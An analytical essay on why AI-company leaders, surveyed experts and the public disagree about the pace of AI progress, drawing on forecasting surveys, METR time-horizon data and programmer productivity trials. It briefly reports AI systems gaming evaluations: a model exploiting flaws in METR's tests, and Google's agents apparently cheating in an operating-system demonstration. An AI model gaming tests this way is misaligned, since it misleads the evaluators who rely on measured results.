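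Tom Cunningham, an economist, argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree about the economy mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance (a measure of spread) in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into its sources. About 84% of it came from each economist's own uncertainty. Another 16.1% came from disagreement about how fast the economy would grow at a given pace of AI progress, and only 0.3% from disagreement about how likely rapid progress is. The other economic outcomes and groups showed the same pattern.

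This is a real finding about forecasts of growth, but it would be a mistake to conclude that experts agree about the pace of AI. In the paper's method, disagreement about pace contributes

Var(p) × (g₁ − g₀)²

where p is each person's probability of rapid progress, and g₁ and g₀ are the group's average growth forecasts with and without it. Economists expect rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth by 2030, so the second factor is small and even wide disagreement about p hardly matters. If they expected it to add 20 points, the same disagreement would contribute about 400 times as much. And economists do disagree about the pace, since the middle half of them put the chance of slow progress anywhere between 17% and 60%.

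The method also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement about which of those is more likely as disagreement about economics. Correcting for this would probably change the result by only a percentage point or two, because the median growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by just 0.6 points. A bigger worry, which the paper acknowledges, is that two people who both assume "rapid" progress may be imagining very different AI systems, one that just meets the description and one far beyond it. Karger and colleagues say that their sample and scenarios may both miss the most extreme beliefs in the industry.

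### What the leaders of AI companies forecast

Several leaders of AI companies have publicly predicted rapid progress. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that month that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote in December 2024 that AI was almost certain to exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta as saying that superintelligence is "in sight", a phrase that gives no date.

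Murphy and colleagues summarise the leaders as expecting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind doesn't quite fit that summary. In August 2025 he expected something like AGI in five to ten years (2030 to 2035), possibly at the lower end of that range.

Surveyed experts expect AGI much later. LEAP's spring 2026 wave asked them when a majority of the panel would agree that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100. The median expert's forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening by 2039. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's demanding definition, an AI system on the market must beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The company leaders were vaguer, and some of them may have had a lower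 standard in mind. But Amodei's "almost all humans at almost all things" is about as demanding, so definitions probably explain only part of the gap of more than 20 years.

The gap on jobs is also wide. Amodei warned in May 2025 that unemployment could reach 10–20% within one to five years. The AI experts in the Chicago Fed survey forecast 8% for 2050, even when told to assume rapid progress.

### Who speaks and who answers

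The leaders may not be typical of their staff. People who start or run a company in order to build AGI presumably believed from the start that it was feasible fairly soon, and they also have money at stake. Employees who expect dramatic progress have more reason to talk about it than those who don't. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 expect AGI by 2030 and 800 expect it later. If 10% of the first group and 2% of the second speak publicly, the public hears 20 people predicting AGI by 2030 and 16 predicting it later. A view held by a fifth of the researchers then makes up more than half of the public statements. These numbers are invented, but short timelines will be overrepresented whenever the people who hold them are more likely to speak publicly. Journalists probably add to this, because a prediction of AGI in two years makes a better headline than a tentative one with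 no date.

Open letters have a similar problem. "Pacing the Frontier", the employees' letter of July 2026, shows that at least as many employees as signed it care about the speed of AI development. It is weaker evidence about the typical insider's forecast, because those who didn't sign may have disagreed with the letter, worried about their jobs or never seen it. Employees could also sign because they distrust the safeguards, regardless of when they expect AGI.

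Well-known people in the field also dissent. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, has long argued that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, won't lead to human-level intelligence. His objection is to the method and doesn't imply any particular date. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has said that AGI is about a decade away. People often cite him as a sceptic, and he is more sceptical than Amodei, but his estimate is still much earlier than the median LEAP expert's estimate of 2050. Prominent AI researchers' forecasts may therefore be earlier overall than those of surveyed experts, even if they vary just as much.

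Surveys could err in the other direction because so few insiders answer them. For the industry group, Karger and colleagues drew 454 people from leading model developers and 1,755 from well-funded AI companies, with some overlap between the lists. Thirty completed the survey, or about one in 70, compared with about one in 22 of the policy researchers. The survey took eight hours and paid $100 an hour, which is unlikely to persuade a senior researcher at a frontier company to take part. Employees who think the next two years will be decisive may be the least willing to spend that much time, and some may fear revealing confidential results. The survey also showed respondents historical data for each economic question, which Karger and colleagues suggest may have pulled forecasts towards past trends.

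These problems don't necessarily make surveys understate what insiders expect. People who enjoy forecasting AI and answer long surveys about it may expect faster progress than their colleagues do. With a response rate this low, the results could be biased in either direction.

### A sample that would decide it

To settle the question, researchers would need to survey a random sample from the staff lists of the frontier companies, including engineers and researchers as well as the people who speak for the company. The survey would have to be anonymous and short, perhaps 15 minutes, and use the same questions as LEAP in the same month. By a rough calculation, comparing about 150 insiders with LEAP's 263 experts from outside the industry would be enough to detect a gap as large as the one between experts and the public. Getting 150 responses at the Chicago Fed survey's response rate would take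 about 11,000 invitations, so in practice the companies would have to cooperate. They could, for example, give staff paid time to answer while an outside body kept the individual responses.

Even a clear gap wouldn't show whether working at an AI company changes people's expectations or whether people who already expect fast progress are more likely to apply. Researchers could separate the two by surveying the same people before and after they join a frontier company, along with similar researchers who stay at universities. If expectations rise only among those who join, something about the work or the workplace is changing their minds.

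## What can people close to the work see that others cannot?

People who build AI models, or work with them all day, may have four advantages in judging how fast the models are improving. They can use new models before the public can. They use the best public models instead of free ones. They often use them for software and mathematics, where progress is easiest to see, and they are more likely to know the trend data. Only early access is closed to outsiders, since anyone can look up the trend data and anyone with enough money can pay for the best public models.

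There is decent evidence that these advantages exist, but researchers have hardly tested whether they explain why experts and the public make different forecasts.

### Models that only employees can use

An AI company usually has a new model for weeks or months before its customers do. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 over 10 business days before Anthropic released it on 22 September 2026, so Anthropic had the model at least two weeks before its customers did.

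Companies keep other models in-house for longer. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to prepare METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the study covered three recent models that Anthropic hadn't released when METR published its findings on 5 November. Anthropic had finished training the first of them in July, so employees could have been using it for at least three months by then.

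A three-month lead is short compared with the differences between forecasts. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a model three months ahead has a time horizon about 1.7 times as long (2^(3/4) ≈ 1.7). The real lead may be smaller, since an unreleased model isn't always much better than the public ones. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), an informal post on the forum LessWrong, compared two of the unreleased versions with public models of the same date and put their lead at about three weeks of progress. In LEAP, the public's median date for an 80% time horizon of eight hours was seven years later than the experts'. Superforecasters gave an earlier date than either group, and presumably very few of them had used an unreleased model.

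Early access may matter more for what it shows about the pace of progress. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had already published a figure of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Anthropic's figure is already a large acceleration and lies well within METR's interval. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, therefore goes too far in saying that the acceleration is visible only to people who count the unreleased models. But those models do make it harder to believe that Anthropic made a single jump with its Claude Mythos model and then carried on at the old pace, which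 thezvi concedes one could argue from the public models alone.

The same blogger reports that METR's team had not expected much acceleration. If so, well-informed people changed their minds after seeing inside data, which is probably the best evidence that access matters.

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it from METR's report. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, but accepted that removing them makes METR's work harder to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that the report "is missing too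 much", and notes that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for its access.

METR had access to the redacted material, but writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure about it too. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the estimate of 1.9 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. According to Infobae, METR found no significant obstacle to progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times and has little confidence in this conclusion.

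Information about the risks of AI models can take even longer to become public than the models themselves. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, assessed the models Anthropic had nearly four months earlier, on 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

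### Free chatbots and paid agents

Most people judge AI by a free chatbot, and for a long time the free ones were much weaker than the paid ones. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, are much better at difficult tasks. Just after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Sam Altman published figures on how many people used them (quoted in Willison, 2025). Before GPT-5, fewer than 1% of free users used a reasoning model on a given day, and afterwards 7% did. Among subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan, the share rose from 7% to 24%.

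Even among paying ChatGPT users, more than nine in ten were not using the better models, known as reasoning models, on a typical day. Before GPT-5, users had to pick these models from a menu, and evidently most didn't bother. Fast Company (2025) gave this as the reason OpenAI expected so much more enthusiasm for GPT-5 than it got. The daily figures exaggerate the gap somewhat, because someone who used a reasoning model once a week would not be counted on most days. They are also more than a year old, and no comparable figure for 2026 seems to be public.

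Willison (2023) quoted the business professor Ethan Mollick, who used to ask his audiences which version of ChatGPT they had tried. Almost every hand went up for the free version and almost none for GPT-4, which then required a subscription. Mollick suspected that this was why most people were unimpressed by a technology that excited a minority.

The Decoder reports that Andrej Karpathy made a similar argument in April 2026, describing two groups who talk past each other. One tried free or outdated models and laughs at their mistakes. The other uses the latest models professionally, as agents that can restructure a large program or find security holes on their own. His example of an outdated product was ChatGPT's free voice mode, which gets silly questions wrong in popular videos. Willison (2026) pointed out that a user would expect the AI that talks to be the smartest one, but the voice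 mode's knowledge cutoff was April 2024, two years earlier. In his essay comparing the present with February 2020, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer also complained about people who judge AI by its free versions.

Since then, the gap between ordinary and professional use has probably grown. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, puts the median OpenAI researcher's use of coding agents in October at $2,400 a day at list prices, and that of the heaviest tenth at $23,000 or more. One day's use at the median would pay for ten years of a $20-a-month subscription. This overstates the difference in use, because a subscriber can get far more than $20 worth of computing at list prices. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), says that agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, and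 that more than two thirds of researchers run at least four agents at once.

It's less clear how all this affects people's forecasts. People who expect a lot from AI are more willing to pay for it, so a survey showing that paying users expect faster progress wouldn't prove that using the paid models had raised their expectations. An experiment could settle this by giving a random half of the participants a month with a good agent and some help using it, then asking everyone for forecasts, but nobody seems to have published one.

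The limited evidence doesn't suggest that being close to the work has a large effect on forecasts. Computer scientists are presumably among the heaviest users of coding agents, but in LEAP's February 2026 wave they gave rapid progress a lower chance than economists did. Karpathy had used the best tools for years when he forecast in October 2025 that AGI was ten years away. Fortune (2025) reports that he called his timeline "five to ten times pessimistic" compared with many public predictions, and argued that demos and benchmarks make models look more capable than they are. He may have changed his mind since, but he could also consistently believe that the public underrates current models and that AGI is far off.

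### Progress that a programmer notices and a cook does not

Chatbots gave a good answer in 2023 when asked what to use instead of buttermilk, and they give much the same answer now. That answer had little room to improve, so someone who asks such questions doesn't see the years of progress. A programmer easily notices the progress, because models could write ten lines of code for them in 2023 and can now write a working program.

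The way companies train models adds to the difference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and the training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. This works well when a computer can check the answer, such as a mathematical proof or code with tests. It's much harder to apply to choosing a research direction or writing a good short story, because nobody can check the result automatically (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

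METR has measured how uneven AI capabilities are across tasks. A main contributor to its time-horizon research wrote in METR (2026) that time horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a screen and clicking on things. He put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks that need more judgment. In one, AI models designed new tests for AI, and according to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

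In *AI #196*, a blog post from the same month, thezvi reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The post's table of contents also calls AI models "remarkably bad" at writing. A claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis needs stronger evidence than a blog post. But if the proof holds, a mathematician and a novelist could form opposite views of the same model in the same week, both for good reasons.

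OpenAI's agents did better at some office work than at some programming. OpenAI estimates that they completed research tasks without human help 79% of the time for monitoring training runs and 25% of the time for writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives broader categories from the same update, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Success probably depends on how large and complex a task is, as well as whether a computer can check it. The rates also depend on which tasks researchers give the agents, and researchers may give them harder programming tasks because they trust them more with programming.

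People use different AI products for different things. *What ChatGPT Users Want* describes ChatGPT's users as increasingly likely to be young, female and looking for information, while people use Claude overwhelmingly for computing and mathematics. These differences may change what users expect of AI, but that is a guess. It fits the LEAP result that the public expected lower scores on very hard maths problems than experts did, but not the public's higher forecast for the Millennium problems.

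### The trend that METR measures

Trend data are the one advantage of people close to the work that anyone can get for free, since METR publishes its measurements. In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, an engineer at Google DeepMind describes them as "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI matters. But the graph circulates mostly among researchers, engineers and businesspeople on X, so people outside those circles may never have seen it.

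Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of mostly software tasks and times them, then has each AI model attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, p(t) is the model's chance of success, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

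Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled every six to seven months. More recently it has doubled about every four months, a figure that Newsroom America wrongly attributes to METR's original graph. At the faster rate, the time horizon grows eightfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold when it doubles every seven months.

The recent pace is hard to measure precisely. In March 2025 the best model had a time horizon of 59 minutes, according to the critical post *How to game the METR plot*. In February 2026 METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR (Cotra 2026). That increase over about 11 months implies a doubling roughly every three months, but the ends of the confidence interval imply doubling times of about two and five months.

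### Why people misread repeated doubling

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how fast a repeatedly doubling quantity grows. Suppose the best model's time horizon is one hour and doubles every four months. Someone who sees it rise from one hour to two in the first four months, and extends that rise in a straight line, will expect it to gain one more hour every four months.

| Months from now | Doubling every four months | Straight line |
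|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 4 | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 8 | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| 12 | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| 24 | 64 hours | 7 hours |

The straight-line and exponential projections match at four months and are still fairly close at eight, but after two years they differ by a factor of nine. The straight-line projection takes 21 years to reach a 64-hour time horizon.

People who extend an exponentially growing series of numbers treat it as if it grew in a straight line. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) summarises the research on this mistake and traces the finding back to Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975). Later experiments found the same with duckweed spreading over a pond. Paying people for correct answers doesn't remove the bias, and neither does mathematical training or experience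 with growing quantities. Those who understand exponential growth least tend to be especially confident in their wrong answers.

Stango and Zinman (2009) also linked the bias to households' financial decisions. With compound interest, a deposit of $1,000 at 7% a year grows to about $7,600 in 30 years, but someone who adds $70 for each year expects $3,100. The same person will underestimate what a long-running debt costs.

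During the second half of March 2020, Lammers and colleagues ran three online studies of Americans to test whether the bias could be corrected. In the first, participants guessed the number of US coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their average guesses rose almost in a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so participants underestimated the growth by 46%. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did.

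In the second study, half of the participants first read a short warning that people tend to picture steady growth, but cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses became more accurate, though still too low, and they supported social distancing more than the others did (p = 0.019). In the third study, all participants knew the current number of cases and the doubling time, and they forecast the number of cases 15 days ahead. Half gave only a final number, and the other half forecast in five steps of three days each. The second group's final forecasts were 173% higher, or almost three times as high, and this group also supported distancing more (p = 0.024).

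The third study is the most relevant to AI. Both groups knew the doubling time, but it helped the first group little until they applied it step by step. Someone who has heard that time horizons double every four months may likewise not expect a one-hour horizon to reach 64 hours in two years. However, the effects on support for distancing were modest, and earlier attempts to teach people to avoid the bias had mostly failed. The researchers suspect that theirs worked because the threat was so personal and so constantly in the news, neither of which is true of AI progress for most people in 2026.

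Other pandemic studies found similar results. Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020), in *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, showed people from many countries several weeks of real case numbers and asked them to predict later weeks. Their bias in predicting exponential growth was stronger in countries at a later stage of the outbreak, so experiencing the growth evidently didn't eliminate it. In a German study of students, *What Makes Young People Think Positively About Social Distancing*, 39% strongly underestimated exponential growth in an example.

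Nobody seems to have run such an experiment with AI trends. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI may be another case of people failing to understand exponential growth, and *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) makes the same claim, but neither tests it. Researchers could test it cheaply by showing one group METR's past measurements, having another group work through the doublings in steps, and comparing their forecasts.

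LEAP's forecasts from spring 2026 allow a rough check in the meantime. A straight line from the 80% time horizon in April through the public's median forecast for December reaches eight hours in spring 2029, about eight years before the public's median date for that milestone. The experts' line reaches it in September 2028, more than a year before their median date. The superforecasters' date of 2028 matches their line. The public and the experts both expected slower progress than a straight line would give, so exponential growth bias alone can't explain their answers.

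People who know the data can still forecast too low. Cotra knew the trend in January 2026, but by March she thought her forecasts for the year were much too conservative.

### A curve read correctly can still bend

People can understand exponential growth and still not know whether a particular quantity will keep growing exponentially. The coronavirus studies illustrate this. Cases that double every three days grow 32-fold in 15 days, so the roughly 200,000 US cases at the end of March 2020 would have become 6.4 million by mid-April. The actual number was well under a million, partly because people stayed at home, and a straight line through the last days of March would have come closer to it.

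Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that an S-shaped curve with its steepest point already past fits the METR data at least as well as an exponential. They offer this as a sign that forecasts of continued exponential growth are fragile, not as a forecast of their own. METR replies in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the data show no sign of a slowdown, and that the left half of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data can shift the predicted ceiling enormously. The measurements since then favour METR. If the steepest point had passed, each gain in hours should be getting smaller, but the step to Opus 4.6 was the largest so far. METR's argument also means, however, that the data couldn't have revealed a slowdown in advance.

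Lewis (2026) objects more fundamentally in *General capability* that no scale exists on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement. Going from one minute to two and going from 8 hours to 16 are both one doubling, but nobody knows whether they are equal steps in capability. "AI is improving exponentially" therefore describes hours on METR's tasks, and a different measure might give a straight line.

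METR has been fairly frank about the weaknesses of its numbers. Its January list of cautions gives an interval for Claude Opus 4.5 of under 2 hours to over 20, and the author writes that he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5. METR has too few long tasks, and for most of them it estimated how long a person would need instead of timing anyone. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique, counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range in which the best models of 2025 were improving.

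The problem gets worse as models approach the limit of what the test can measure. METR (2026) reports that fixing one modelling mistake in March lowered its time-horizon estimates by up to 20% for recent models and by less for older ones. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model before it, and the result depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts.

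A time horizon is also easy to overinterpret. Some work isn't worth automating below a 98% success rate, let alone at 50%. METR's tasks are self-contained, so they resemble what a newly hired contractor could do without knowing the project. Someone who knows the project would finish sooner, so METR's task lengths overstate how long similar work would take them.

OpenAI's figures from its own research show that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours. Their 50% time horizon on real work, the task length at which they succeed half the time, was therefore probably two or three hours, far below the 12 hours that METR measured for a model released in February. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the well-known charts badly overstate what AI can do on the job. He seems right about the level, but OpenAI's agents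 still improved quickly. In March they completed only 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks, and in October they completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. The length of task they could complete 23% of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months, unless researchers had started giving them easier work.

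## What can mislead people close to the work?

People who work with AI every day can badly misjudge how much it helps them. In a 2025 trial, AI made programmers take 19% longer, but they thought it had cut their working time by 20%. The tools have improved a lot since then, and nobody has managed to repeat the trial properly. There is less direct evidence for the other suspected causes of error, which are money, selection, agreement among colleagues, and generalising from software to other work. Most of this evidence concerns how much AI changes people's output, so it gives less reason to doubt what insiders report about the models' capabilities.

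### Money and careers

Many employees of frontier companies own shares whose value depends on what investors expect from AI. They have a motive to talk up rapid progress and perhaps to believe in it.

The companies also decide what outsiders see. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt, for about $900. The Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) examined the claim with three colleagues in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. The "single prompt" was thousands of lines long, and Google had rerun the task after an earlier attempt in which the agents seemed to cheat. Google released neither the code nor the logs. Kapoor and Narayanan still counted the demonstration as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for a very long time without getting stuck.

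Companies that merely use AI exaggerate its effects too. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) cites a survey in which 59% of US hiring managers admitted to emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes, because it sounds better than financial trouble. Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies to tick a box on mass-layoff notices if AI was a cause. By late May 2026 only one company had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. The true share could be higher, since blaming AI on an official form might be bad publicity.

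Financial interest doesn't always favour optimism about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecast very rapid progress, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him his equity. OpenAI later said it wouldn't take the equity away. Other insiders have called for slower development, which could reduce the value of their own shares. Being willing to lose money is good evidence that a person is sincere, but sincere people can still be wrong. And a call for a slowdown isn't always a sacrifice, because a leading company might benefit if everyone has to slow down.

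### Who joins, and who agrees with whom

People who expect AI to transform the world soon have an obvious reason to work on it. Suppose one in ten young AI researchers expects AGI within five years, and these researchers are six times as likely as the others to join a frontier company. They will then make up 40% of the researchers who join, before any of them has seen anything inside. (The numbers are invented.)

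This would explain why a belief is common at a company without showing that it is false. Some employees may have had good evidence before they applied, and people who doubt that AI will matter much choose other jobs. LEAP's industry experts forecast much the same progress as the others, so the effect is probably small across the AI industry, but it could be large at the few frontier companies.

Once inside, colleagues read the same posts and hear the same rumours, so their mistakes tend to coincide. If ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, the average opinion of n people is only as reliable as that of

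n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. With 100 colleagues and a correlation of 0.3, this comes to about three. A hundred engineers who agree that AGI is near may therefore add little to what the first few said.

Nobody seems to have measured this correlation at a frontier company, and correcting for LEAP's many experts with ties to effective altruism hardly changed its results. Sceptics can follow the crowd too. After the disappointing launch of GPT-5, Narayanan and Kapoor noticed a surge of interest in their argument that AI will spread slowly. They wrote in *AI as Normal Technology* that this was strange, because their argument doesn't depend on how good any one model is.

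### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran with the AI tools available from February to June 2025. The 16 programmers worked on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve, and had contributed to them for five years on average. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict quality standards.

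Each programmer listed real tasks from their work, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task. Because they had defined the tasks before the toss, they couldn't make AI look more productive by splitting the work into smaller pieces. When they could use AI, most chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models available. METR paid them $150 an hour. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and each task took two hours on average.

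The researchers estimated

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

and adjusted for how hard the programmers had expected each task to be. If S is negative, AI saves time. They also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to forecast the result. The last column applies each figure to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Estimate | Change in time | 100 minutes become |
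|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | −24% | 76 |
| Programmers' belief after the study | −20% | 80 |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 |

The confidence interval for the measured slowdown runs from 2% to 39% more time, so its size is quite uncertain. But a 20% time saving is far outside the interval.

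The programmers knew roughly how long their tasks took but were wrong about whether AI had helped. Their forecasts of how long tasks would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). They also recorded their own working time on each task, and the 19% figure comes from those records.

Screen recordings may partly explain this. When AI was allowed, programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They were also idle a little more often, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some found working with AI less tiring, so they may have mistaken ease for speed, although Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence on this.

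The trial also suggests that financial interest isn't the main cause of such errors. The machine-learning experts included staff of frontier companies, but economists were just as wrong, and the programmers had no obvious stake in the answer. The outside forecasters could all earn up to $50 or $100 for accuracy. Most people seem to have assumed that a tool this impressive must save time.

Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from the slowdown. The programmers they studied were experts working on code they knew very well, in mature projects with many unwritten rules. AI could save a lot of time on a new project or in unfamiliar code, and the researchers expected better models to help even these programmers.

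### Why METR couldn't repeat the trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, including 10 from the first. METR (2026) reported in February that with AI, tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new programmers 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable for estimating the real effect.

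Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without it, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. A pay cut to $50 an hour probably made this worse. If a programmer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would halve the time for three of them and make no difference to the rest, it saves her 15% of her time. But if she holds back those three, the trial will show no saving.

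METR therefore thinks the true time savings were probably larger than it measured. It also had trouble measuring how long tasks took, because some programmers ran several agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was running. One programmer didn't finish any of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

By then the tools had changed too. Willison (2026) quoted Karpathy as writing in February that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". So the 2025 slowdown is weak evidence of how much time AI saves programmers now. It's better evidence that people can misjudge those savings, but no one has measured whether they misjudge them as badly with the newer agents.

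A METR survey from May 2026 gives some reason to think the problem persists. The median respondent said AI had made them three times as fast and their work worth 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on how the question was asked. Respondents estimated that AI had already made their work worth 1.3 times as much in March 2025, when the trial was finding a slowdown. The comparison is loose because the survey asked different people, and asked about value rather than time. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey, and METR suspects they had its earlier findings in mind. If so, knowing about the bias makes people's estimates more cautious but not necessarily more accurate.

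### Why capability can run far ahead of adoption

Even insiders who are right about capability can be wrong about how soon it will change the economy. "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, makes this argument and distinguishes four stages. Narayanan's slides about the essay, which share its title, illustrate them with software. Researchers first create a capability, such as a language model. A company then turns it into a product, such as a code editor with AI. Early adopters use the product to make simple apps for themselves. Finally, people and institutions adapt, perhaps until everyone has software made for their own needs.

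Different things limit the speed of each stage. A product has to be reliable as well as impressive, users have to learn what it's good for, and organisations have to change how they work. Some uses also require new laws. A better model can shorten the first stage without shortening the last by much. American air traffic control, for instance, still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although better technology exists.

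In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant. They expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing quickly. A faster rise in METR's time horizons is therefore not evidence against their view.

They also think that popular figures exaggerate adoption by counting people who have access to AI or have tried it. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors said they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The original essay made the same point about workers. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, the essay cited an estimate that 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours.

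Adoption can still feel very fast. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are enthusiastic users themselves, attribute this to the way AI features are released. People who wanted the internet in the 1990s had to wait until they could afford a computer, and had usually tried it somewhere else first. New AI features reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them. They mostly decide not to, but having to decide so often makes the change feel rapid.

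AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that there are strict speed limits on AI progress. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. The second objection is a good one, because how fast a technology spreads is a poor guide to how different the world will be afterwards.

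### Much more code, somewhat more software

Software is a favourable test for people who expect AI to have rapid effects, because programmers adopted it early, the models are especially good at programming, and few laws restrict its use. Two large studies in 2026 examined how much more software programmers produce with AI.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target for each engineer to complete twice as many pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it goes in. The company paid for AI tools without limiting their use. The data cover 802 programmers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

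They compared each programmer's output before and after starting to use AI, then adjusted for the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. For example, if a programmer goes from 10 pull requests a month to 13 while those colleagues go from 10 to 11, the estimated effect of AI is an increase of about 18% (13/11), not 30%.

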